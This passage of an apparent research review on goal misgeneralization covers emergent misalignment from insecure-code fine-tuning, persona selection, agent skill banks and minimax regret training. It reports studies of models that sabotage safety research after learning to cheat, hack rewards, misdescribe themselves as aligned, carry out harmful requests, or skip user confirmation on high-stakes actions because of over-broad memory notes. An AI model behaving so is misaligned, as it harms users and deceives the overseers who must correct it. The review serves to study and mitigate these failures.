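Here r is the expected reward for the next step, P gives the probabilities of the next observation, and W measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

Hong and colleagues tested this in a grid world where the learner's early steps move the goal. Going right from the start puts the goal in a safe corner, while going down puts it in a corner surrounded by lava. Half the recordings came from a policy that usually took the dangerous route, and the rest from random movement. Cloning the best quarter of the runs reproduced the dangerous route. CQL headed for the safe corner but often went down first, so the goal was no longer there when it arrived. They think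 its network had not retained the early steps. When they added the distance above to its training, it consistently took the correct route. In a maze that the learner saw only through a first-person camera, the same addition raised the average reward from 0.43 to 0.58 for the most distant starting point. It made almost no difference to a language model that played Wordle, apparently because ordinary training had already produced a good summary.

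In the key example, such a summary helps only if the key affects rewards or consequences. If everyone gets a reward of 1 for entering C and the door opens for everyone, the histories (A, B) and (K, B) lead to the same results, so a perfect summary of this kind would merge them and restore the unsafe join. The summary would keep them apart if the reward depended on permission, or if the recordings showed the door staying shut for people without a key.

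## How language models combine scattered training data into new dispositions

The learner that walked through the staff door went wrong because its data left out who held a key. Written text also leaves out a lot about its writers, but a language model becomes good at guessing it, because knowing whether a doctor or a prankster wrote a forum post helps the model predict the next word. This ability may explain why a few thousand narrow training examples sometimes change a model's behaviour on subjects the examples never mention.

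A language model is an offline learner in a loose sense. In pretraining, developers train it to predict the next word in an enormous, fixed body of text. They then usually fine-tune it on a smaller fixed set, such as questions with good answers. In neither stage does the model act and see what happens. (The reinforcement learning that many developers add afterwards is not offline.)

The comparison fails in two ways. First, a stitching learner joins recordings at a state they share, but documents have no such state. Their effects combine because training on each one adjusts the same network, so a thousand documents can together teach it something that none of them contains. Second, pretraining supplies much of the structure. The model already has a lot of information about cities, birds and villains before fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning has created a new disposition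 or brought out an existing one.

### A city that no example names

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) introduced the term "inductive out-of-context reasoning" for when a model infers a hidden fact from many training examples and uses it later. "Out-of-context" means the evidence was in the training data, not in the prompt.

In one task, the researchers renamed Paris "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, to predict its distance and direction from cities at least 2,000 km away. A distance places Paris somewhere on a circle around the known city, and a compass direction narrows this only to an arc, so no single example identified Paris. They trained each model on five renamed cities at once, with 5,045 examples per city. They also added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to memorised figures.

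When asked which city a number stood for, ten models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. Given a choice between a typical food of the hidden city's country and foods from neighbouring countries, they gave the right food an average probability of 57%. The training included no questions of either kind. The models essentially failed when up to 200 of the examples were put in the prompt instead of being used for training, although they had no chance to reason in writing.

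A model could do all this by picking Paris from the cities it had already learned about. That doesn't fully explain the results of another task, in which the hidden fact was an arithmetic function. The models learned even functions such as x + 883, which pretraining is unlikely to have covered well. They could already add, but they had to infer the number from the examples. They struggled with more complicated functions and were only slightly better than the baseline at composing two of them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. Both are old models, so we can infer little about current ones from their failures.

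### Recognising a chatbot by its habits

Abduction is inference to the most likely explanation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it has rained. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether a model can do this when the possible explanations come from its training data. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three made-up chatbots, with no demonstrations of the chatbots' behaviour. Pangolin replies in German, Albatross gives the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels.

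The researchers then showed each model a conversation in which it had apparently behaved like one of the chatbots, and asked for its name. GPT-4o became more likely to call itself Pangolin after replies in German, but the models otherwise did poorly. After replies full of words beginning with vowels, GPT-4o was less likely to call itself Axolotl than it had been with no examples.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained models in stages on replies with more and more of these words. GPT-4o picked up Axolotl's habit more fully if it first trained on descriptions of Axolotl. This is a small case in which a character's origin is known, because the researchers put Axolotl into the model themselves and later examples brought it out more easily. However, the comparison model skipped the first round of training. A model trained on descriptions of another chatbot would have been a better control.

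### Old bird names and insecure code

Researchers use the term weird generalization for cases where training on a narrow habit changes a model's behaviour far outside it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a model that was trained to use archaic names for birds and then also answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. For instance, it stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. That fact can't be worked out from bird names alone, so the model must have drawn on what it had already learned about the period when people used those names.

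Emergent misalignment is a harmful effect of the same kind. Betley, Tan and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to put security holes into code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% across a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter.

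Betley and colleagues later repeated the experiment on a base model, which has been pretrained but not trained as an assistant. The probability of a misaligned answer was 58% when the training dialogues attributed the insecure code to an "assistant" and 6% when they attributed it to "User_2". With secure code, it was below 3% under both labels. One plausible reason is that the model had already learned from pretraining that an assistant is supposed to help, so insecure code from an assistant suggested sabotage, while the same code from an anonymous user could be explained by poor programming.

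The effect also occurs in reinforcement learning. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's summary of the account by Marks and colleagues, reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Claude did not express this desire when the training prompts explicitly asked it to cheat.

### Choosing a character or building one

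Marks and colleagues explain these results by supposing that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional villains and robots. Later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example then acts as evidence about what the Assistant is like, so using archaic bird names is evidence that it lives in the nineteenth century, and secretly sabotaging code is evidence that it is malicious.

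The averaged policy from the section on value passing gives a way to state this more exactly. For a language model, the hidden context h can stand for the character who is writing, and the probability of a reply y to a prompt x is

p(y | x) = Σ_h p(y | x, h) p(h | x)

Selection means that fine-tuning changes the weight p(h | x) on each character h, but not how that character replies, p(y | x, h). Construction means that fine-tuning adds a new character to the sum. Marks and colleagues mostly describe selection, but they also allow for some refinement.

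The answer affects whether emergent misalignment could involve a composed objective. No example in the fine-tuning set shows anyone seeking power, so if the model came to pursue power, that objective would be new relative to those examples. But the pretraining text contains many villains who seek power. If fine-tuning selected one of them, the model would be pursuing a demonstrated goal, which would make it a substituted goal on a very large scale.

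A reader commenting on *The persona selection model* on LessWrong objected that this account could explain almost any result. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so if the fine-tuned model had stayed harmless, the account's supporters could have said that the model had correctly inferred a careless author. The reader wanted predictions made in advance. A co-author replied that the added lines always contained a vulnerability, often for no apparent reason, and that what matters is whether malicious behaviour becomes more common than before training. The reader still disagreed about the code, but admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away.

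The rarity of saboteurs matters much less when thousands of examples appear to come from one assistant, which weakens the objection about careless programmers. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one author in 10,000 is a saboteur who leaves a security hole in 95% of programs, and the rest are careless and leave one in 30%. One insecure program raises the odds of sabotage to only about 3 in 10,000. But if the same author wrote all the examples, each insecure program multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.30, and eight are enough to make sabotage about as likely as carelessness.

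The calculation also predicts that mixing in good data should quickly weaken emergent misalignment. Saboteurs in this example rarely write secure programs, so one secure program cancels out more than two insecure ones. However, *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which diluting the bad data hid the misalignment from general tests. The misalignment remained on prompts that resembled the harmful training examples. This could still be selection, if the mixed data point to a character who behaves badly only in certain situations.

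### Structure that was there before fine-tuning

If fine-tuning selects a character, some trace of that character should exist in the model beforehand. Nadaf looked for one in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, first with an instruction that presented the speaker as reckless and then with one that presented the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the differences in the model's internal activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf summarised these differences as a few directions in that activity for each of four unrelated topics. The directions from different topics overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

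Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding these directions to the original model, with no harmful fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The second result is stronger evidence that fine-tuning selects structure already in the model, because the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so there may have been nothing to generalise. Nadaf also notes that the model had already been trained as an assistant, so the structure might not come from pretraining.

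In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to trace such structure back to text. They applied sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler features, to four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features connected with sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to talk an assistant out of its rules. In Gemma 3 27B, artificially strengthening one feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Only a fifth of the features the researchers had picked as likely causes had such an effect, but random features almost never did.

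The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features that had caused misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model generated from the same content did.

The persona account can explain this, because a story about a villain is evidence about the villain, while a harmful answer to a user's question is evidence about the assistant. But Vetter and colleagues point out that what matters might be the model-generated phrasing rather than the question-and-answer format, and the persona account doesn't obviously predict that.

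A model's state before fine-tuning also appears to affect which questions it later answers badly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted alignment scores after fine-tuning from the activity that the test questions produced in the model beforehand.

### What selection leaves unexplained

If fine-tuning changed only how much weight a model gives each character, the characters themselves should stay the same. Costa and Vicente (2026) tested this in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* by having models play 100 different people and answer a moral questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 48% after fine-tuning on secure code.

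The same person's answers to the same question also became less stable. Averaged over four model families, a measure of this stability fell by 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code. Much of the damage therefore came from fine-tuning in general, though the harmful data made it worse. None of the four families showed a detectable loss on a test of general knowledge, so the models had not simply become less capable. Pure selection can't explain why characters were damaged, but damaging a character is also different from building a coherent new one.

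Another explanation concerns the training algorithm. *Knowingly Wrong* summarises an argument by Soligo and colleagues that models learn broad misalignment because it is an easier solution than being harmful on just one subject. This is compatible with selection, because an existing character that is harmful everywhere might be what makes the broad solution easy.

Some of the basic findings are also fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment and then seemed to reverse it with only 40 safe examples. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and most of this rapid recovery disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths. In Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs on code, the insecure examples led to misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of cases and the educational versions in 4.5% to 8.0%. This reverses the original contrast,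 one of the main reasons for thinking that intention matters. These runs show that the original result depends on the set-up, but they don't refute it, because the rates are low and come from a fairly small model.

### Experiments that could separate the two

Adding a known character to the training data would test selection directly. A LessWrong commenter proposed inventing two assistants. John likes the beach, football and Renaissance art, while Sam likes the beach, basketball and Dutch painting. Researchers could train some models on documents about John and others on documents about Sam, then train all of them to like the beach. If the John models also came to like football and the Sam models came to like basketball, the beach examples would have selected a character. Axolotl was a simpler version of this test, with one habit per chatbot.

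Construction is harder to demonstrate, because researchers would have to know that a character was absent from the pretraining text. They could train a model from scratch on text they controlled. Some people in the text would have each of several harmless traits, but nobody would have all of them, and nobody would have the further disposition that the traits together suggest. The researchers would then fine-tune the model on separate examples of the traits. If the model consistently showed the further disposition, it must have combined the traits into something new. Even then, it would have made the character from familiar parts, as GPT-3.5 made x + 883 from addition and a number, so the result could lie between selection and construction.

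Changing the pretraining text is a less demanding test. Tice and colleagues, cited by Marks and colleagues, found that adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to pretraining made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. A sharper test would remove stories about villains and check whether training on insecure code still caused broad misalignment. If it did, selecting a villain from those stories could not fully explain the misalignment, though the model might still assemble a villain from scattered examples of spite and dishonesty.

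Researchers can also change how the model represents a character before training it on harmful examples, without changing the examples themselves. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) first trained a model, under a label such as "Playful Mentor", to respond to ordinary web text as it would by default. A second stage taught it bad habits under the same label, including reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Adding the first stage reduced the gap that measured how far reward hacking stayed confined to the Playful Mentor from 18.5 points to about zero, so the habit spread much more widely. For a character called "Competitor", the gap fell from 34.6 points to 2.0. The existing relationship between characters therefore affects how far a new habit spreads, as selection would suggest, but the experiment doesn't show where the characters came from.

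### Whether a persona is an objective

A nineteenth-century manner doesn't meet the opening section's behavioural test for an objective, because it affects the model's answers without steering towards any one outcome. A malicious persona comes closer, but a malicious assistant might give dangerous medical advice in one conversation and insult the user in the next. The persona is therefore more like the hidden context h, from which many goals could follow, than a single goal g.

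Most tests of emergent misalignment also score answers to separate questions. When a model writes that it would like to rule the world, it has not taken any steps towards doing so.

Even the persona is not always consistent. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on six harmful datasets. They asked each fine-tuned model 350 questions, ten times each, and asked it whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system.

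| Fine-tuning data | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten | Trials in which the model chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The bottom three models behaved harmfully but described themselves as aligned. A single malicious character could explain this if it were deceitful and hid its nature, but then the persona account would fit both patterns, which was the LessWrong reader's complaint. Weckauff and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that training can strengthen harmful behaviour without much changing how a model describes itself. Their preliminary analysis of the models' internal activity supports this, finding that harmful behaviour and self-description were represented almost independently. The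 harmful behaviour was also not very reliable, since every model gave harmful answers to more questions over ten attempts than in a single attempt.

Claude's sabotage of safety research is better evidence of an objective than hostile answers, because sabotage affects something outside the conversation. To establish an objective, researchers would need to see whether the model kept undermining the research across different projects, found another way when they blocked the first, and continued even when honest work would have earned more reward. Comparing the model with a merely careless one would also help, since careless work can ruin a project too.

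Marks and colleagues leave open whether such an objective would belong to the Assistant character or to the underlying network, which might have goals of its own. If it belongs to the character, they expect it to have familiar causes, such as ambition or resentment, because the network learned the character from human writing. Testers would then have some idea of what to look for. They would have much less guidance if long reinforcement learning gradually produced goals unlike those of any character in the pretraining text.

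## Harmless skills reused for harmful requests

A language model agent can gain new abilities from written instructions in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Many agents now use instructions that they or other models have written. After a successful run, a model turns what happened into a short procedure, called a skill, and saves it in a skill bank. When a new request arrives, the system finds the most relevant skills and adds them to the prompt. *SkillRL* (2026) describes a bank in which some skills contain general advice that the agent always receives, while others apply to one kind of task.

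Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, built their main skill banks as follows:

1. The system keeps only successful runs on harmless tasks and discards failed or repeated actions.
2. It groups the remaining actions into overlapping sequences of two to five, and replaces details such as web addresses with placeholders.
3. A language model writes up each sequence with a title, a sentence about when to use it, numbered steps and a way to check the result.
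4. For each new request, the system retrieves the three skills closest to it in meaning.

One skill contains instructions for downloading a picture, editing it and posting it on social media with a caption. To advertise a sale, an agent could combine this with a skill for looking up prices, even if no recorded run used both. This is stitching in a loose sense, with a saved file or a looked-up price as the waypoint.

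The model that writes the skills is given the agent's actions but not the original request. The skill bank therefore omits why anyone wanted the task done, much as recordings of behaviour omit the demonstrator's hidden context. The caption placeholder can be filled with either an advertisement or libel.

### The same requests with and without skills

Zhang and colleagues tested agents built on five fairly small language models. They used three benchmarks made up of pairs of requests, one harmless and the other related but harmful. The benchmarks had 150 pairs of household tasks for a simulated robot, 101 pairs of tasks with online tools, and 65 pairs of longer computer tasks. The agents attempted every request with and without skills, and everything else stayed the same, including an instruction to act safely.

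In one example, someone asks the agent to microwave a mobile phone. Without skills, the agent recognises the danger and refuses. With skills that contain only general procedures, it still recognises the danger but puts the phone inside and switches the microwave on.

The main measure was the unsafe action rate, the share of harmful requests on which the agent took at least one action that broke the benchmark's safety rules. The table shows averages over the five models, in per cent.

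| Tasks | Accuracy on harmless requests, without skills | With skills | Unsafe action rate, without skills | With skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 64.1 | 71.5 | 55.2 | 70.9 |
| Online tools | 64.6 | 75.4 | 24.7 | 30.9 |
| Computer use | 32.3 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 58.5 |

Averaged over the three benchmarks, accuracy and the unsafe action rate both rose by 10.3 percentage points, though the exact match is a coincidence. The unsafe action rate rose in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.2 to 21.0 points. Skills that experts wrote without using any agent's runs raised it by 12.7 points on average, so the problem doesn't depend on agents learning unsafe behaviour from their own past runs.

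Zhang and colleagues also compared individual runs with and without skills. Of the 151 runs that were safe without skills, 50 became unsafe with them, while only 11 of the 165 unsafe runs became safe. These counts match the results for a single model, Qwen3-30B. Agents behave somewhat differently each time, so chance explains some of the changes. But if safe runs became unsafe by chance as often as unsafe runs became safe, chance would account for only about 10 of the 50 changes from safe to unsafe.

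In 24 of those 50 runs, the agent took an unsafe action but did not complete the harmful task. A test that counted only completed harmful tasks would have missed these runs.

The unsafe action rate does not distinguish between an agent that refused and one that was too incompetent to do anything dangerous. An earlier experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured refusals directly. After a large coding model collected strategies from ordinary programming tasks, its refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Stored experience can therefore make an agent more willing to comply with harmful requests, as well as more capable.

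### Which part of a skill has the effect

Zhang and colleagues tested whether any added text would have the same effect by replacing the relevant skills with random skills from the same bank or with unrelated text of the same length. The average unsafe action rate was 53.4% with relevant skills, 43.4% with random skills, 39.1% with unrelated text and 43.1% with no added text. Random skills therefore made almost no difference on average, but they raised the rate on household tasks, perhaps because instructions for finding and moving objects apply to almost any request of that kind.

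In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of memory, built from harmless tasks. On harmful web tasks, GPT-4o's rate of harmful compliance rose from 37% to 51% with this memory, but only to 38% when the researchers instead lengthened its instructions by the same amount. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the rate rose from 17% to 22% with the memory and stayed at 17% with the longer instructions.

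Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the retrieved skills. In another condition, they replaced the skills with the original records of the runs. The table gives unsafe action rates for Qwen3-30B in per cent.

| Text added to the prompt | Household | Online tools | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 22.8 | 53.8 |
| Original records | 70.7 | 24.8 | 60.0 |
| Skills without their steps | 67.3 | 16.8 | 58.5 |
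| Steps alone | 78.7 | 35.6 | 64.6 |
| Full skills | 86.7 | 30.7 | 66.2 |

The numbered steps caused most of the increase in unsafe actions. Removing them lowered the unsafe action rate on all three benchmarks, and on two of them the rate fell below the rate without skills. Removing the descriptions had mixed effects.

Full skills also led to more unsafe actions than the records they came from, by 5.9 to 16.0 points. One possible reason is that a record of someone posting an advertisement is clearly about an advertisement, while the skill made from it covers posting anything. The experiment can't confirm this, because turning a record into a skill also changes its length, wording and layout.

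Installing skills does not always make an agent more likely to comply with a harmful request. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same harmful request with and without skills installed. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials without skills and in 11 or 12 of 18 with each skill set. The request was direct and explicit, so the skills may have had little to add, and the researchers scored written replies rather than actions. Both that paper and *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) still find that unmodified public skills that seem safe individually can combine into harmful sequences.

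### Where the harmful aim comes from

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the harmful aim comes from the request, not from an objective the agent composed itself. The agent that microwaves a phone on request has recombined its abilities without the judgement about when to use them.

One could object that the agent's full goal was to do as asked unless that was dangerous, since every prompt included a safety instruction. On this view, the agent dropped a condition, like the robot that delivers medicine to a sleeping patient, and substituted the simpler goal that the successful runs had served. The skill banks make this mistake more likely because they contain only completed tasks and no refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that storing refusals as well limited the rise in harmful compliance, but the agents also refused more harmless requests.

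Neither interpretation involves an agent that seeks harm unasked. To look for one, researchers have to measure harm on harmless requests.

### Improving skills can make them less safe

Developers often let agents refine their skills through practice. Zhang and colleagues ran 100 rounds of this on two of the benchmarks. In each round, a language model proposed changes to the skills, and the system kept them only if they improved performance on harmless tasks. Accuracy rose by a further 9.6 points on average, but the unsafe action rate also rose by 4.9 points, and every final skill bank had a higher rate than the one it started from. The selection rule could not have prevented this because it was based only on harmless tasks.

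Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, studied what happens when some of the practice tasks are malicious. In their example, a user asks a coding agent to send private settings files to an outside address and save this as the standard set-up. Much later, someone asks only for the standard set-up, and the agent sends the files again.

The researchers tested 21 combinations of agent and skill-writing method, all using the same language model. Each agent alternated between malicious and harmless tasks, then faced new harmless tasks with only its skill bank carried over. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 went on to do harm on the new tasks. On average, harm occurred on 13.1% of these tasks, compared with 1.5% when the researchers replaced the malicious practice with harmless practice.

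Agents with only harmless experience rarely did harm when nobody asked for it, which is some evidence against a composed objective. The harm after malicious practice doesn't require a new objective, because sending the files was the malicious user's goal and an agent that follows the saved steps will send them again. If the agent looked for another way to send the files after someone blocked the address, that would suggest it had adopted the goal.

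### Permission that outlasts its task

An agent can cause harm even when its past experience and the current request are both harmless, if it applies what it learned too broadly. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do list, and the agents wrote notes for later sessions. With these notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped a necessary check in 35% to 81% of trials on simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing where a large payment would go. They almost never did so without the notes. In an audit of 599 notes, 93% gave the agent more freedom than the user had given it.

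As with the unauthorised entry through the staff door, the stored information omits the condition that made the action acceptable. Accurate notes would not completely solve the problem, since full transcripts of the same conversations also led to unchecked actions in 10% to 60% of trials.

In another version of the experiment, which comes closer to an unintended goal, the user asked the agent to prioritise speed on one small task. According to a judge model, 77% to 99% of the resulting notes recorded speed as a lasting goal, depending on which model wrote them. With such notes, Sonnet 4.6 acted without the user's confirmation in more than half of the high-stakes trials that required it. This is best described as a substituted goal, because an earlier user had wanted speed.

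Shao and colleagues found something similar with proxy goals. They gave agents invented histories in which certain actions, such as granting refunds in a customer-service role, had earned high ratings. Leading models of the time chose those actions in more than 60% of cases, at the expense of the customer or the business. They never did so without the histories. The researchers had written most of the histories to invite this mistake, so the figure doesn't measure how often it would happen in practice. The result does show that a model can pick up a proxy goal from its prompt, without any training.

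### Checking actions before they happen

Zhang and colleagues also tested a safeguard that does not change the skills. Before each action, a language model reads the request, up to 20 earlier steps and the proposed action, then allows or blocks the action. It does not receive the skills or the agent's reasoning. Blocking an action ends the run. The table shows percentages for Qwen3-30B.

| Tasks | Unsafe action rate with skills | With skills and check | Accuracy without skills | With skills | With skills and check |
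|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 86.7 | 44.0 | 62.2 | 70.3 | 67.6 |
| Online tools | 30.7 | 6.9 | 69.2 | 79.0 | 71.9 |
| Computer use | 66.2 | 20.0 | 50.8 | 60.0 | 52.3 |

The check prevented many more unsafe actions than the skills had added. But on online tools and computer use, it also cancelled most of the accuracy gained from the skills, perhaps partly because an agent whose action is blocked has no chance to try a safer one. On household tasks, the agent still acted unsafely on 44% of harmful requests even with the check.

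Mao and colleagues tried to make the skills themselves safer, with a system that removes unsafe steps when the agent saves a skill and retires skills that later cause harm. With two skill-writing methods on one agent, the system reduced harm on the new tasks from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also reduced task completion from 53.3% to 40.7%. With a gentler version, the agent completed 52.0% of the tasks, and harm was 5.3%.

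*SkillHarness* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores when a skill may be used as well as how to carry it out. The system learns these conditions from failures and detected risks as well as successes. For example, it may require the user's consent before the agent submits personal data. Only 1 of its 46 learned skills broke the benchmark's safety rules, compared with 17 of 39 and 12 of 16 for two methods that learn mainly from successes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions cover only the kinds of risk the agent met while learning.

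## Training and testing methods that reduce wrong goals

Training can correct a wrong goal only in situations where the wrong goal and the right one lead to different behaviour. The original CoinRun training had no such situations. Methods for reducing wrong goals therefore mostly work by finding or creating them, or by asking someone what the agent should do in them. Most of this research uses agents that learn by trial and error, and only some of it applies to offline learners.

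### Training for the worst case

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average return over the training situations. Suppose a mouse learns to find cheese in 1,000 mazes, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 999 of them. Finding the cheese earns a reward of 1. One policy always runs to the corner. Another always heads for the cheese but reaches it with probability 0.998 in every maze.

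| Policy | Return with cheese in the corner | Return with cheese elsewhere | Average return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Heads for the cheese | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The average slightly favours the policy that ignores the cheese. Regret is the difference between the best return that any policy could get in a maze and the return that this policy gets:

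G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is the maze, V is the expected return, and the maximum is over all policies π′. Minimax regret training searches for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible, so a single informative maze can determine which policy is chosen. Maximising the lowest return would work less well, because if one maze has no path to the cheese, every policy has a lowest return of 0 and they all score the same. Under minimax regret, that maze has no effect on the choice, because every policy's regret there is 0.

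*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compares the two kinds of training mathematically. It calls a situation a level, and divides levels by whether they can expose a proxy goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than some amount C. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment, and returns run from 0 to 1. Since training is never perfect, the paper assumes that it ends within a small distance ε of the best possible result. It then proves two theorems:

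- If α is no larger than ε, training on the average can produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best true return.
- Minimax regret training always produces a policy within ε of the best true return, whatever the mixture of levels in deployment.

For example, suppose that 0.5% of training levels are distinguishing, training ends within 0.01 of the best result, every deployment level is distinguishing, and C is 0.5. Training on the average could then lose more than half of the achievable return, while minimax regret training could lose at most 0.01.

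Average training is vulnerable because failing completely in the distinguishing levels lowers a policy's average by at most α. The guarantee for minimax regret holds because a policy that observes the whole level could in principle act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. If the policy can't observe everything relevant, even the best one may have some regret, and the guarantee weakens by that amount.

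The theorem about average training shows only that the agent could learn a wrong goal, not that it will. Both theorems concern levels that the developer can train in and where the reward is correct. The developer does not need to know in advance what the proxy is.

The guarantee also covers only objectives that reduce reward. If the hospital robot's reward doesn't penalise waking patients, a route that passes the ward six times may have almost no regret, so the method would do little to discourage it. A composed objective about the route could persist for the same reason.

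### Three small worlds with mice and cheese

The researchers tested the idea in three grid worlds. In one, the cheese is usually in the corner of a maze. In another, it is usually on a dish, so reaching the dish is the proxy. The third is a version of keys and chests in which most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while the distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also did runs with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels.

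One group of agents trained on levels drawn at random from this mixture. For the others, a second program kept a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and often trained the agent on those. A more advanced version, ACCEL, also made small random changes to the stored levels, such as moving a wall. Estimating regret requires an estimate of the best possible return in each level. The practical estimate was the highest return the agent had achieved there, and the researchers also computed the exact best return for comparison.

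Random training produced the wrong goal in the corner and keys worlds until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the right one. In the dish world, 1% was enough to prevent this. In the corner world, all the regret-based methods produced the right goal at 1%, and some needed even fewer distinguishing levels. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three worlds at every share of distinguishing levels above zero.

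On the keys and chests task, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than random training. Chests are so scarce in the distinguishing levels that the agent seldom collects many by chance. The highest recorded return is then too low, which makes the estimated regret too small, and the program skips the levels that would have helped. The exact calculation avoided this problem, but developers will rarely be able to do it for a realistic task.

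The regret-based methods also worked less well when distinguishing levels were extremely rare, because the program can't store a level it has never come across. When the original mixture contained none, ACCEL could still prevent the wrong goal, but only if its random changes could create distinguishing levels, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner.

### What this leaves for an offline learner

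An offline learner can't collect new recordings with the cheese in a different place, so the nearest it can come to minimax regret is to give some existing recordings more weight. If a dataset has 10,000 recordings and ten of them are informative, counting each of the ten a hundred times raises their share of training from 0.1% to about 9%. The learner might then memorise those ten instead of learning the rule behind them. If the dataset has no informative recordings, reweighting doesn't help.

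Choosing the weights is hard too. The grid-world methods measured the current policy's return by running it, so they only had to estimate the best possible return. An offline learner must estimate both from the same recordings, so a high regret estimate may be an error. Pessimism about unfamiliar actions limits some of these errors, but it doesn't reveal which goal the designer meant.

Developers can also extend the data. *ASTRO* (2025) describes a system that generates new trajectories to join recorded ones, using a learned model of how the world responds to actions. Such a system might generate a maze run with the cheese in an unusual place, but the run would contain no new information about whether the designer wanted the cheese or the corner, so someone would have to supply the right reward or action. The bridging recordings that stopped a robot arm from relying on camera angles worked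 because people made them for that purpose. A developer with a simulator could similarly use regret to find informative situations in it, then record demonstrations of them.

### Asking which goal was meant

When the data fit several goals, a developer can also have the system list them and ask which is right. Armstrong and colleagues tried this on CoinRun with an algorithm called ACE. Their agent first learned from the usual levels. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

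A person can choose between the two functions by looking at one high-scoring image for each, which provides a single bit of information. After that choice and 100,000 more steps of training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of new levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent and 65.42% for a "prudent" version that maximised the average of the two functions without asking anyone. The agent given the answer also went back for the coin in the level where the standard agent had jumped against the wall.

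This is a real improvement, but the paper's title overstates it by referring to "solving" goal misgeneralization. The agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and ACE is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it arrived at such a convenient pair of hypotheses. ACE also needed new experience, though not new rewards. An offline learner might manage with new, unlabelled recordings, as long as they show the coin away from the end of the level.

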